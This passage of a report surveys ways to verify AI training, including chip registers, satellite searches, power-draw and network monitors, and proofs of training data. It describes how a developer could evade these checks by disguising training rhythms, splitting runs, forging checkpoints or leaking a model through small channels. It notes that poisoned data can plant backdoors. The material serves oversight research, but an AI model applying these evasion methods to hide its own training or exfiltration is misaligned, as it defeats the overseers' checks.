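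Splitting a run among several data centres is less of a problem for Shavit's scheme, because inspectors sample chips from the register wherever they are. But it undermines rules that exempt small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers keep reducing the communication that such training needs.

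### Checking who rents the chips

A developer might keep a training run out of its own records by renting chips under another name. Some researchers want cloud companies to establish the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of computing power, as banks must do with their customers. The checks would cover the customer's real owners, its key staff and its stated purpose. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari rates the idea as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new research.

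One proposal would have each cloud company add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the warning came at half the threshold, a customer could avoid it by dividing a run that just reaches the threshold equally among three companies. The companies could catch this by pooling their totals, but only if each had correctly identified the customer, so identity checks need to cover the account's real owners as well as the name on it. These measures would not detect a run on a developer's own chips.

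### Looking for data centres nobody declared

Wasil and colleagues list several ways to look for secret data centres without the suspected country's permission. Governments can study satellite images, follow large payments and examine customs records. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, the extra chips may be in an undeclared one. Governments already do similar work to enforce arms-export rules and detect money laundering. However, a developer may be able to hide purchases behind shell companies or use chips it already has.

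Large data centres are the easiest to find in satellite images. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is conspicuous on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed if the developer is deliberately hiding it.

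Satellites can't enforce current thresholds because a developer could cross them with data centres smaller than those sizes. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is above the EU threshold. With 10,000, a developer could pass California's threshold of 10^26 in the same time. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips first and searching for buildings as a supplement.

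Tracking is easiest for chips that factories have not yet made. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the scheme needs. The world now has 20.2 million, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of those to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Investigators may still not know where a chip is, even if they know who owns it. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house only about 15% of all the chips, although it looked only for large, visible sites.

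The largest hidden cluster could have at most a million chips, and a site of that size would be hard to build without anyone noticing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that puts a data centre under water to avoid satellites. The developer would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build underwater data centres, and that company's employees could report the project.

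If every new chip entered a register, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. But any chips they missed would become more useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after two years the same chips could train a model that would previously have needed nine times as many.

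## Can power use or network traffic give away a hidden training run?

An auditor who has found a developer's chips still has to learn what the chips are doing, preferably without relying on the developer's software. Chips use electricity for every operation, and their output has to leave the building. In 2026 researchers tested several ways to monitor the electricity use and designed a way to record the network traffic.

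### Why training has a rhythm

Chips that train a model together draw more power while computing than while exchanging their corrections to the weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which this cycle repeats about once a second. Computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

The workload is less regular when serving users than when training, because the software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier measurements in cloud data centres that are consistent with this. Training left about 3% of the rated power unused because the chips peaked together, while serving users left about 21%.

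The rhythm stands out more as the number of chips grows. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls in step, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, compared with only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) if the chips fluctuate independently. A single chip has no others to exchange results with, and on one Nvidia A100 the rhythm changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Monitors attached to single chips therefore need other clues, such as the short, quieter phase in which the chip updates the weights.

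### Why total energy is not enough

A simpler check would compare the site's total electricity use with the work the developer declared. The same three researchers tested this idea on A100s in a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Of the operations they measured, the one that used the most energy used about 25 times as much as the one that used the least, mainly because of differences in number format. Even within one common 16-bit format, energy use varied by a factor of two depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying.

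The auditor has to allow for that variation, which leaves room for hidden work. As a share of what the machine could do at full speed, the most that could go unnoticed is the smaller of

[h × (r₁ − r₀) + e] ÷ r and (1 − h) × g.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation might need, and r is the least energy a hidden operation might need. The term e covers uncertainty about idle power, and g is how much faster the hidden work could run in another number format. The first expression limits hidden work by energy and the second by free time on the chip.

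In the worst case, the declared work takes 42% of capacity. The measured energies, in trillionths of a joule, give (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51, or about 1.16. The second expression gives 0.58 × 2, which is also 1.16. Measuring total energy therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a case with at least 41% hidden.

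If the auditor can re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the limit falls sharply, to 5.9%. Over 90 days at a site with 100,000 A100s, that would still leave room for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU threshold. Compute accounting based on energy alone is therefore weak, and most of the 2026 studies look at the pattern of power use instead.

### Readings from inside the chip

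Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. They used the data to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, that distinguishes training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

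Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier with 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining it after each round. For most families, the classifier did well even when it had not been trained on any examples from that family. It did worst against disguises they designed after studying how it worked, catching 43% to 87% of them. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. That result matters more because the largest models need thousands of chips, but no test used more than eight at once.

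A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. If it applied to every 30-second window, one chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day. In practice the errors would probably cluster on a few kinds of work.

A chip's owner could also forge the readings, because it controls the software that reports them. Forgery is less of a risk when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer controls only its own programs. If a developer splits a run between cloud companies, each company could therefore use the classifier to check whether its part was training. To use the classifier on a chip's owner, an auditor would need chips with tamper-resistant reporting, which do not yet exist.

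### A probe on the power cable

An auditor can measure a chip's power use without relying on its software by clamping a probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

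Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. To simulate an unanticipated disguise, they gave the classifier examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the other. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. They wrote that rule to fix a weakness they had already found, so the improvement is weaker evidence about disguises they have not tried.

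An auditor can record the work a developer has declared and flag anything that looks different, without needing to anticipate disguises. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200 GPU. The reference recordings covered reading prompts, generating answers and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

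The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated answers for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, though a test that short can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour.

The auditor has to make the reference recordings on the developer's own chips, which gives the developer a chance to corrupt them. In one test, training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every window of one hidden run, and raised no extra alarms on declared work that might have alerted the auditor. An auditor who checked the monitor by running known training would not have found the problem either, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training.

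Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recordings and test the monitor on training that resembles declared work as closely as hidden training might. Auditors also need recordings from several days, because a monitor given only a short reference recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

Local recordings would still be necessary even with a ready-made classifier. Kimpson tried two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught all the hidden runs in the test but also labelled every sample of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one hidden run completely.

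### A meter on the building's supply

Attaching probes to 100,000 chips would be a huge job. A meter on the building's power supply needs much less access, but the auditor then has to pick out the training rhythm from the whole site's power use. Each training step waits for the slowest chip, so the rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test for a single fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly and 23% when it drifted more.

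They did much better with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency stands out from the others in the same frame, on a logarithmic scale. It then looks for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = (sum of the strengths along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

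Each step is one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. Training leaves a strong line that moves slowly, so a path can follow it while losing few points, but serving users leaves scattered peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses too many points to score highly.

This method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, which cancels out much of a once-a-second rhythm, detection fell to 32%.

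The researchers tested eight disguises at 46 settings, and the method detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. They then found a stronger version of one disguise that hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. But large training runs last for days or months, so an auditor can combine weak evidence from many recordings. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run, combining recordings caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining runs produced too little evidence for the test ever to flag them.

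That disguise makes training less efficient. A small model of 30 million weights trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more compute, and the detection method still caught every run within six hours. Nobody has measured how much extra compute large models would need. If the increase is similar, a developer hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP would need almost twice that much compute, which would make the run easier to find through compute accounting.

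| Place of measurement | Largest test | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own readings | 8 real chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Power cable, classifier | 1 real chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Power cable, comparison with declared work | 1 real chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
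| Building's supply | Simulated site | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | 87% of runs caught within a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study used its own disguises and its own measure of success. The comparison with declared work had the best result, but that study did not test disguises designed to defeat its monitor.

### False alarms and real buildings

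The building meter can detect a steady rhythm, but activities other than training can cause one. Testing a model on a large batch of questions may produce a similar rhythm, and so may a group of servers that only reads prompts. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power-management system on a real A100 chip added a slower rhythm whenever the load varied. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the rhythms their instruments produce, and an auditor could do the same for each data centre. But the auditor would need access to the equipment to compile the list, and a developer who knew what was on it could disguise training as one of the listed rhythms.

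If a developer is allowed to fine-tune models or train below some threshold, the meter can't show whether a rhythm comes from a permitted run or a forbidden one, or how large the run is. The method therefore works best at sites the developer has declared to be only for serving users.

An alarm from the monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged training that calculated new weights and then discarded them, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

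None of these studies tested its detector on a working data centre. The model of training behind the building-level simulations uses published measurements, but its creators could not test it numerically against data from whole facilities, which companies keep private. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of serving users. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate in simulation might have a far higher rate in a building with real customers and cooling equipment.

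Some data centres may install energy storage to protect the grid from the swings in power use that training causes, and enough storage could flatten the rhythm completely. The auditor would then need a meter between the storage and the chips. The simulations did not include reinforcement learning, which can spend much of its time generating attempts and may have a weaker rhythm.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

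Even a reliable alarm based on power use would not show what the hidden work was. Recording a data centre's network traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, could help, because a developer that trains a secret model usually needs to move the model or its output out of the building.

Their device would sit between the point where the data centre decrypts incoming messages and the internal network. It would send the auditor only hashes of the traffic, and the developer would keep the data. The developer would later have to supply the data matching a random sample of the hashes to an isolated facility, which would re-run the computation and compare the output with the record. The auditor would learn the results without seeing the data. Under the sampling rule, a few thousand checks could be enough.

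Storing a data centre's output would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Even if the site wrapped every token in 200 bytes of formatting, a year's output would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

However, hashes do not protect very short messages. If each hash covered a single token, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing many messages at once, to make guessing impractical.

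### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The developer and auditor may belong to rival states that distrust each other's electronics. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why inspecting a chip would not resolve that distrust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing its chemistry in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

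The proposed device relies instead on optical splitters, fused glass fibres that send the same light along two paths. Either side can inspect them with a microscope. The auditor's processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the developer a copy of everything that processor sends. The developer recalculates the hashes to confirm no other information is leaving. The developer's equipment then resends the hashes on a fixed schedule, so the auditor's processor can't pass information through their timing. A second splitter lets the auditor confirm the developer has not altered the hashes.

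Some labels in network messages must also be random for security. Anyone who chose these labels alone could hide information in them, so the developer and the auditor choose them together. Each commits to a string of bits before seeing the other's, and then both reveal them. The device writes 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they match. If the developer chose 1011 and the auditor 0110, the label is 1101. If either side chose at random, the other could not have controlled the result.

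The main remaining gap is in the models' answers, because a re-run does not always reproduce an answer exactly and a developer could hide information in the small differences the auditor has to tolerate. For a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits per second. That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect exact re-runs to close most of this gap if developers record details such as software versions and how they grouped users' requests.

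### What guards and inspectors still have to do

The device records only the traffic on cables that pass through it. Guards and inspectors would have to rule out other cables, radio transmitters, signals sent along power lines and employees carrying out drives. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, sensors that detect radio and sound, and random inspections of the splitters. The aim is to keep secret channels below about one kilobit per second, because eliminating them is much harder. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

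A developer could still use a secretly trained model inside the building and send out only short answers. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to other checks, such as compute accounting or recording the traffic between chips. Cankaya's system overview adds a memory test, in which the auditor fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces of it back by a deadline. A machine that passes has no room left for a hidden model. The test would interrupt work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the drives.

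A false record can produce a mismatched hash, but so can a software fault or a single corrupted bit. The system will not deter cheating if the developer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya's draft recommends testing for common faults before deployment and agreeing in advance how an investigation would proceed, but it does not specify the procedure.

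Nobody has built the complete device yet. Similar equipment already records trades at stock exchanges, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Recording a declared training run would be harder than recording a service to users, because the chips in a training run exchange far more data. The monitored boundary would have to enclose every chip in the run, or the auditor would have to tap the much faster links between them. Engineers are investigating whether they can do that at a realistic cost.

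## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on?

Power meters and network records can reveal undeclared work, but they reveal little about the data used in a declared training run. A developer could report the right chips, dates and compute but omit a collection of pirated books from its list of training data. To rule that out, an auditor needs evidence that the finished weights were produced from the declared data and no other data.

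In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a related check, proof of learning, for disputes over who owns a model. The developer keeps its checkpoints, and an auditor re-runs the training between selected checkpoints. A thief who copied only the finished weights would not have them. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, note that other researchers later forged such records, helped by the small mismatches an auditor has to tolerate between the re-run and the saved checkpoints.

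Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to prove which data a model learned from. This is harder, because a thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training a new model, while a developer with something to hide might pay that much. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next, and that the developer had no practical way to find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights.

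### Re-running a segment

The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. To test one, the auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data in the declared order, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

reproduction error = A ÷ [(B + C) ÷ 2].

A is the distance between the auditor's result and the reported checkpoint. B and C are how far the auditor's run and the reported run moved from the start of the segment. The distance between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. If both runs moved 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, ε, that honest segments almost always meet.

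Honest runs of the same training differ because chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Srivastava and colleagues give an example in which adding 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2 in two orders produces different 16-bit answers. Different models of chip divide up the work differently, so they add numbers in different orders, and the tiny rounding errors grow over thousands of updates.

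Srivastava and colleagues removed the mismatch entirely for small models. Their software calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most of the errors. When a result falls close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer records which way it was rounded and the auditor copies that choice. With this method, three kinds of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with about 120 million.

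Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. An auditor who has repeated a whole run can compare hashes with the developer's, repeatedly halving the range to find the first step where they differ. A run of 18,000 steps needs about 15 comparisons, and a judge then has to re-run only the disputed step. But large developers would probably refuse to train with 64-bit arithmetic, because they use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for speed. *OPEN-1B* (2026) instead uses a fixed data order and operations that give identical results on different hardware, so an auditor with a single device can exactly repeat a step that a whole cluster performed.

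An auditor needs more than the weights to resume training partway through. The checkpoints in *ReplayAudit* (2026) also contain the optimiser state (running averages used to set the size of each weight update), the state of the random-number generator and the position in the dataset. In one audit of fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights, the auditor drew ten steps at random after the record was final, and re-ran 34 steps to check eight of them.

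*SciCheck* (2026) makes the choice of segments unpredictable by drawing them with a number that nobody can know when the developer commits to its hashes, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. After each draw, the developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the others, which saves a lot of storage.

### The memorisation test

Re-running is too expensive to use on every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that could cover them all. They found that a language model briefly fits the text it has just trained on better than it fits other text. They measure this with the model's loss, its error in predicting a text:

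M = average loss on held-out text − loss on the item.

M is the model's loss on held-out text minus its loss on an item the developer declared as training data. Held-out text is similar text that the developer kept out of training. Suppose both losses are 3.0 before a segment of training, so M is 0. If the held-out loss is 2.9 after the segment and the item's loss is 2.7, M has risen to 0.2. If the developer really trained on the declared data, M should rise for most items in a segment at exactly the checkpoint that ends it. If the developer invented the checkpoint, M usually won't rise this way.

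Choi and colleagues tested this by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps. They also examined three models from Pythia, an open family whose creators published the exact order of the training data. The effect appeared in all four models and was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened late in training, when each update changes the weights less. By the last checkpoints, it had nearly vanished in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, but was still clear in the one with 1 billion.

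The same measurement can put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor first finds the threshold that the rise in M falls below for 10% of held-out items. Skipped items should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the threshold too. Dividing the share of declared items below the threshold by 10% gives an upper limit on the fraction skipped. For example, if 2% of declared items fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

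In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit was close to zero for segments the developer had trained honestly, and it distinguished them even from segments where the developer had skipped only 5% of the data. For the smallest Pythia model, the limit was too loose to be useful. A high limit doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, so the auditor would re-run the segment to check.

The auditor makes four loss measurements, each on text equal to 1% of the training data. Two use the declared items, before and after their segment, and the other two use held-out text and items from elsewhere in the run. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. If the run is divided into 18 equal segments, as in the GPT-2 run, re-running each segment adds another 5.6%.

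### Fixing the data order

A developer could pass both tests with a false dataset if it found one that leads to the same model. It might start from weights close to the finished ones, or create training data that moves the weights in the direction it wants. Every segment would match when the auditor re-ran it, because the developer did train on the false data.

Choi and colleagues' defence relies on the seed, the number from which training software generates its random choices. They derive it from the dataset itself:

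seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items in the dataset, and r is a random number the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

To make a training item that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that item. But changing even one character of the item changes the seed, which gives the model new starting weights and reshuffles all the data, so the forger's calculation no longer applies. The only known option is to guess again. Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument and leave a full proof to others.

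The auditor still has to check that the developer followed the required order. If the order were unrelated to the checkpoints, an item from a given segment would have an even chance of showing an above-median rise in M. If 70 out of 100 sampled items do, the probability of this happening by chance is below one in 20,000.

### Which forgeries get through

Each kind of false record leaves different evidence.

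| False record | How the developer makes it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Glued runs | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and later checkpoints that show no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints | Averages two real checkpoints to disguise such a jump | The memorisation test |
| Skipped data | Declares data that it did not use | The memorisation test, then a re-run |
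| Added data | Uses data that it did not declare | A re-run |
| Engineered training | Chooses starting weights or data that lead to the finished model | The seed |

Undeclared added data matters most for copyright and safety. The memorisation test can't detect it because the auditor has no copy of the added text to test. Re-running the training did detect it when Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% computer code. The extra training also changed the weights more than in neighbouring segments, so the auditor could see which segment to check. A developer could avoid this larger change by replacing declared data with undeclared data, but the skipped-data test might then detect the replacement.

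A smaller addition might produce no visible clue. If a developer hides extra data in two of a training run's 144 segments, an auditor who re-runs ten segments at random has only a 13% chance of picking at least one of those two. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or the few poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A developer might also hide a large change by making smaller updates than it reported.

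The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance. The auditor also has to see the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest keeping these in an isolated facility that both sides trust and giving the auditor only hashes outside it. Srivastava and colleagues add that the memorisation test depends on models temporarily overfitting their data, which may not always happen.

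### A fingerprint for every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every weight update instead of relying on occasional checkpoints. A program running alongside the training software takes fingerprints of the batch of data, and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It adds them to a chain in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so the developer cannot change an entry later without being detected. The program records the result before deciding at random whether to re-run the update. In the main tests, it re-ran 1% of updates.

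Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random table with far fewer columns and hashes the much smaller product. A developer could change the weights without changing the product, but Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must affect at least three weights. Each re-run also compares one randomly chosen weight, and this check is more likely to expose a change that affects many weights.

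If the fingerprint registers every false update, each one has a 1% chance of being re-run and exposed. The chance that k false updates all escape is then

0.99^k.

A developer that makes 300 false updates has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but the chance rises to 90% if it makes only ten. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, ten updates covered 4.9 million tokens, enough for several dozen novels. A developer could also keep restarting the run until the program misses every false update, so the auditor has to register each attempt in advance and count any abandoned attempt as a failure.

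Liu and Sharma's measured detection rates closely matched their theory. When they spread undeclared data evenly through a training run, in amounts that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model, the program detected it almost every time. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did much worse on the same task.

The formal guarantee is much weaker against a developer who cheats very carefully. Suppose a developer changes 1,000 of a model's 2 billion weights without altering the fingerprint or the optimiser state. A re-run compares only one weight, so it has a one in 2 million chance of finding the change, and 99% of updates are never re-run. In experiments, Liu and Sharma tried to engineer changes that would evade the fingerprint of a model with 100 million weights, but the fingerprint still revealed them. These results are encouraging, but the proof does not guarantee that such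 changes will be caught.

For a model with 2 billion weights trained on two chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The auditor checks the finished chain and does not need the training data. The program also fingerprints short passages, so anyone who has a text can check whether it appears in the record. A developer could use this to show that a set of test questions was absent from training, although the check would miss reworded questions because their fingerprints would differ.

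All of this depends on the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes secure cryptographic evidence that the program ran correctly, but their fast version relies instead on scrambled code that the developer supposedly cannot forge, copy or alter. They had an AI model, Kimi K3, attack it for eight hours without success, but they acknowledge that this does not replace a professional security audit. Relying on the scrambled code seems reasonable for their public leaderboard of academic models, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could pay for a far more determined attack.

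The record also begins with whatever weights the developer supplies, so a developer could train on hidden data first and start the recorded run from those weights. Choi and colleagues' seed would prevent that in pre-training because it determines the starting weights. For fine-tuning, the auditor would need a separate record of how the developer made the original model.

### Proof without disclosure

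A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince an auditor that it did a secret computation correctly, without revealing the data or having the auditor repeat the work. The developer first commits to its weights and data, much as it would with a hash. Its software then turns each training step into equations between polynomials, such as x² + 3x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. So if the auditor picks a random point from a huge range after the developer has committed, a false equation will almost certainly fail there. Other cryptographic methods hide the values from the auditor.

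These proofs are difficult to produce quickly. *zkDL* (2023) could prove one update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second, but Kaizen, a later system, needs about 15 minutes per update for a small image model (Liang, Guo and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT*, 2026). In return, Kaizen keeps the evidence for a whole training run short. Each proof covers the latest round of training and confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the auditor only has to check the last one (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023).

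Recent work on larger models has concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains small tables of numbers added to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of single updates on models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, using one training example per update. Each proof took 122 to 249 seconds to make and less than 4 seconds to check, and the cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At the slowest of those speeds, proving fine-tuning on 10,000 examples one at a time would take one chip about 93 days, although a developer could divide the work among many chips.

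Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report times of 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA update and under a fifth of a second for a final check of the whole run. Their system ties the proof to a committed list of data sources and licences, and can enforce a quota on how much data comes from each. But it doesn't check whether the list is accurate. If a developer labels pirated text as licensed, the proof will still pass, and somebody has to read the data to discover the false label.

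In a method by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. This could support a claim about performance without revealing the weights, but the proof doesn't cover training, so it can't establish which data produced the model.

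### The 36-month proposal

Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training roughly 500,000 times as expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that this figure reflects how existing systems work and that a different design could reduce the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%. The paper estimates that a usable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029, and that custom verification chips will take six to ten years.

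Most of the saving comes from sampling. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design before training, then hashes intermediate results as it goes. Devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a run that no chips performed. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and gives a zero-knowledge proof only for randomly chosen numbers in the result. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 contains no errors is about 10^−20.

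Earlier systems convert a model's calculations to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would also solve this problem, by proving the chips' actual rounding. That requires every run to be exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the design's overhead. In tests on eight H100s training a model with 7 billion weights, making results repeatable added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead.

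For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the developer would also have to store about 810 gigabytes of weights for each step it might need to repeat, or 81 terabytes for 100 steps. But the proofs could include a running total of the operations performed without revealing the model's design to the auditor. A developer that had promised to stay below a compute threshold could not produce a valid proof after crossing it.

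Nobody has built this system, and its designers list 13 unsolved problems. They consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass (the part of training that works out how each weight should change) for a model with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this, presumably not counting zkDL and zkLoRA because those use whole-number arithmetic. If it proves impossible, they would have to redesign the method.

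| Method | Added cost | What the auditor sees | Largest test | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training compute, plus any re-runs | Data, weights and code | 1 billion weights | Statistical evidence that misses small additions |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A complete second run, in higher precision | Everything needed to repeat the run | About 120 million weights | Exact match, or the first false step |
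| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Fingerprints | 2 billion weights | Random checks, if the recording program is secure |
| Liao and colleagues | About 5 to 13 minutes per training example | Only the proof | 13 billion weights, one LoRA update | Mathematical proof of that update |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 2% to 10%, estimated | Hashes and proofs | Not built | Mathematical proof of sampled steps |

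A commercial auditor with access to confidential files could use Choi and colleagues' tests now and re-run any suspicious segments of training. Rival states would want the secrecy of the zero-knowledge designs, but these are not ready. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet extended theirs to reinforcement learning or to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Liu and Sharma's program could in principle record the attempts that a model trains on in reinforcement learning, but an auditor would need other evidence of how the developer generated those attempts and which others it discarded.

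## How can outsiders detect hidden data use without the developer's records?

A proof of training data requires the developer to share its records or run an auditor's software. Novelists who suspect that a company trained on their books can usually examine only the finished model. The same is true of a company that suspects a rival of copying its product.

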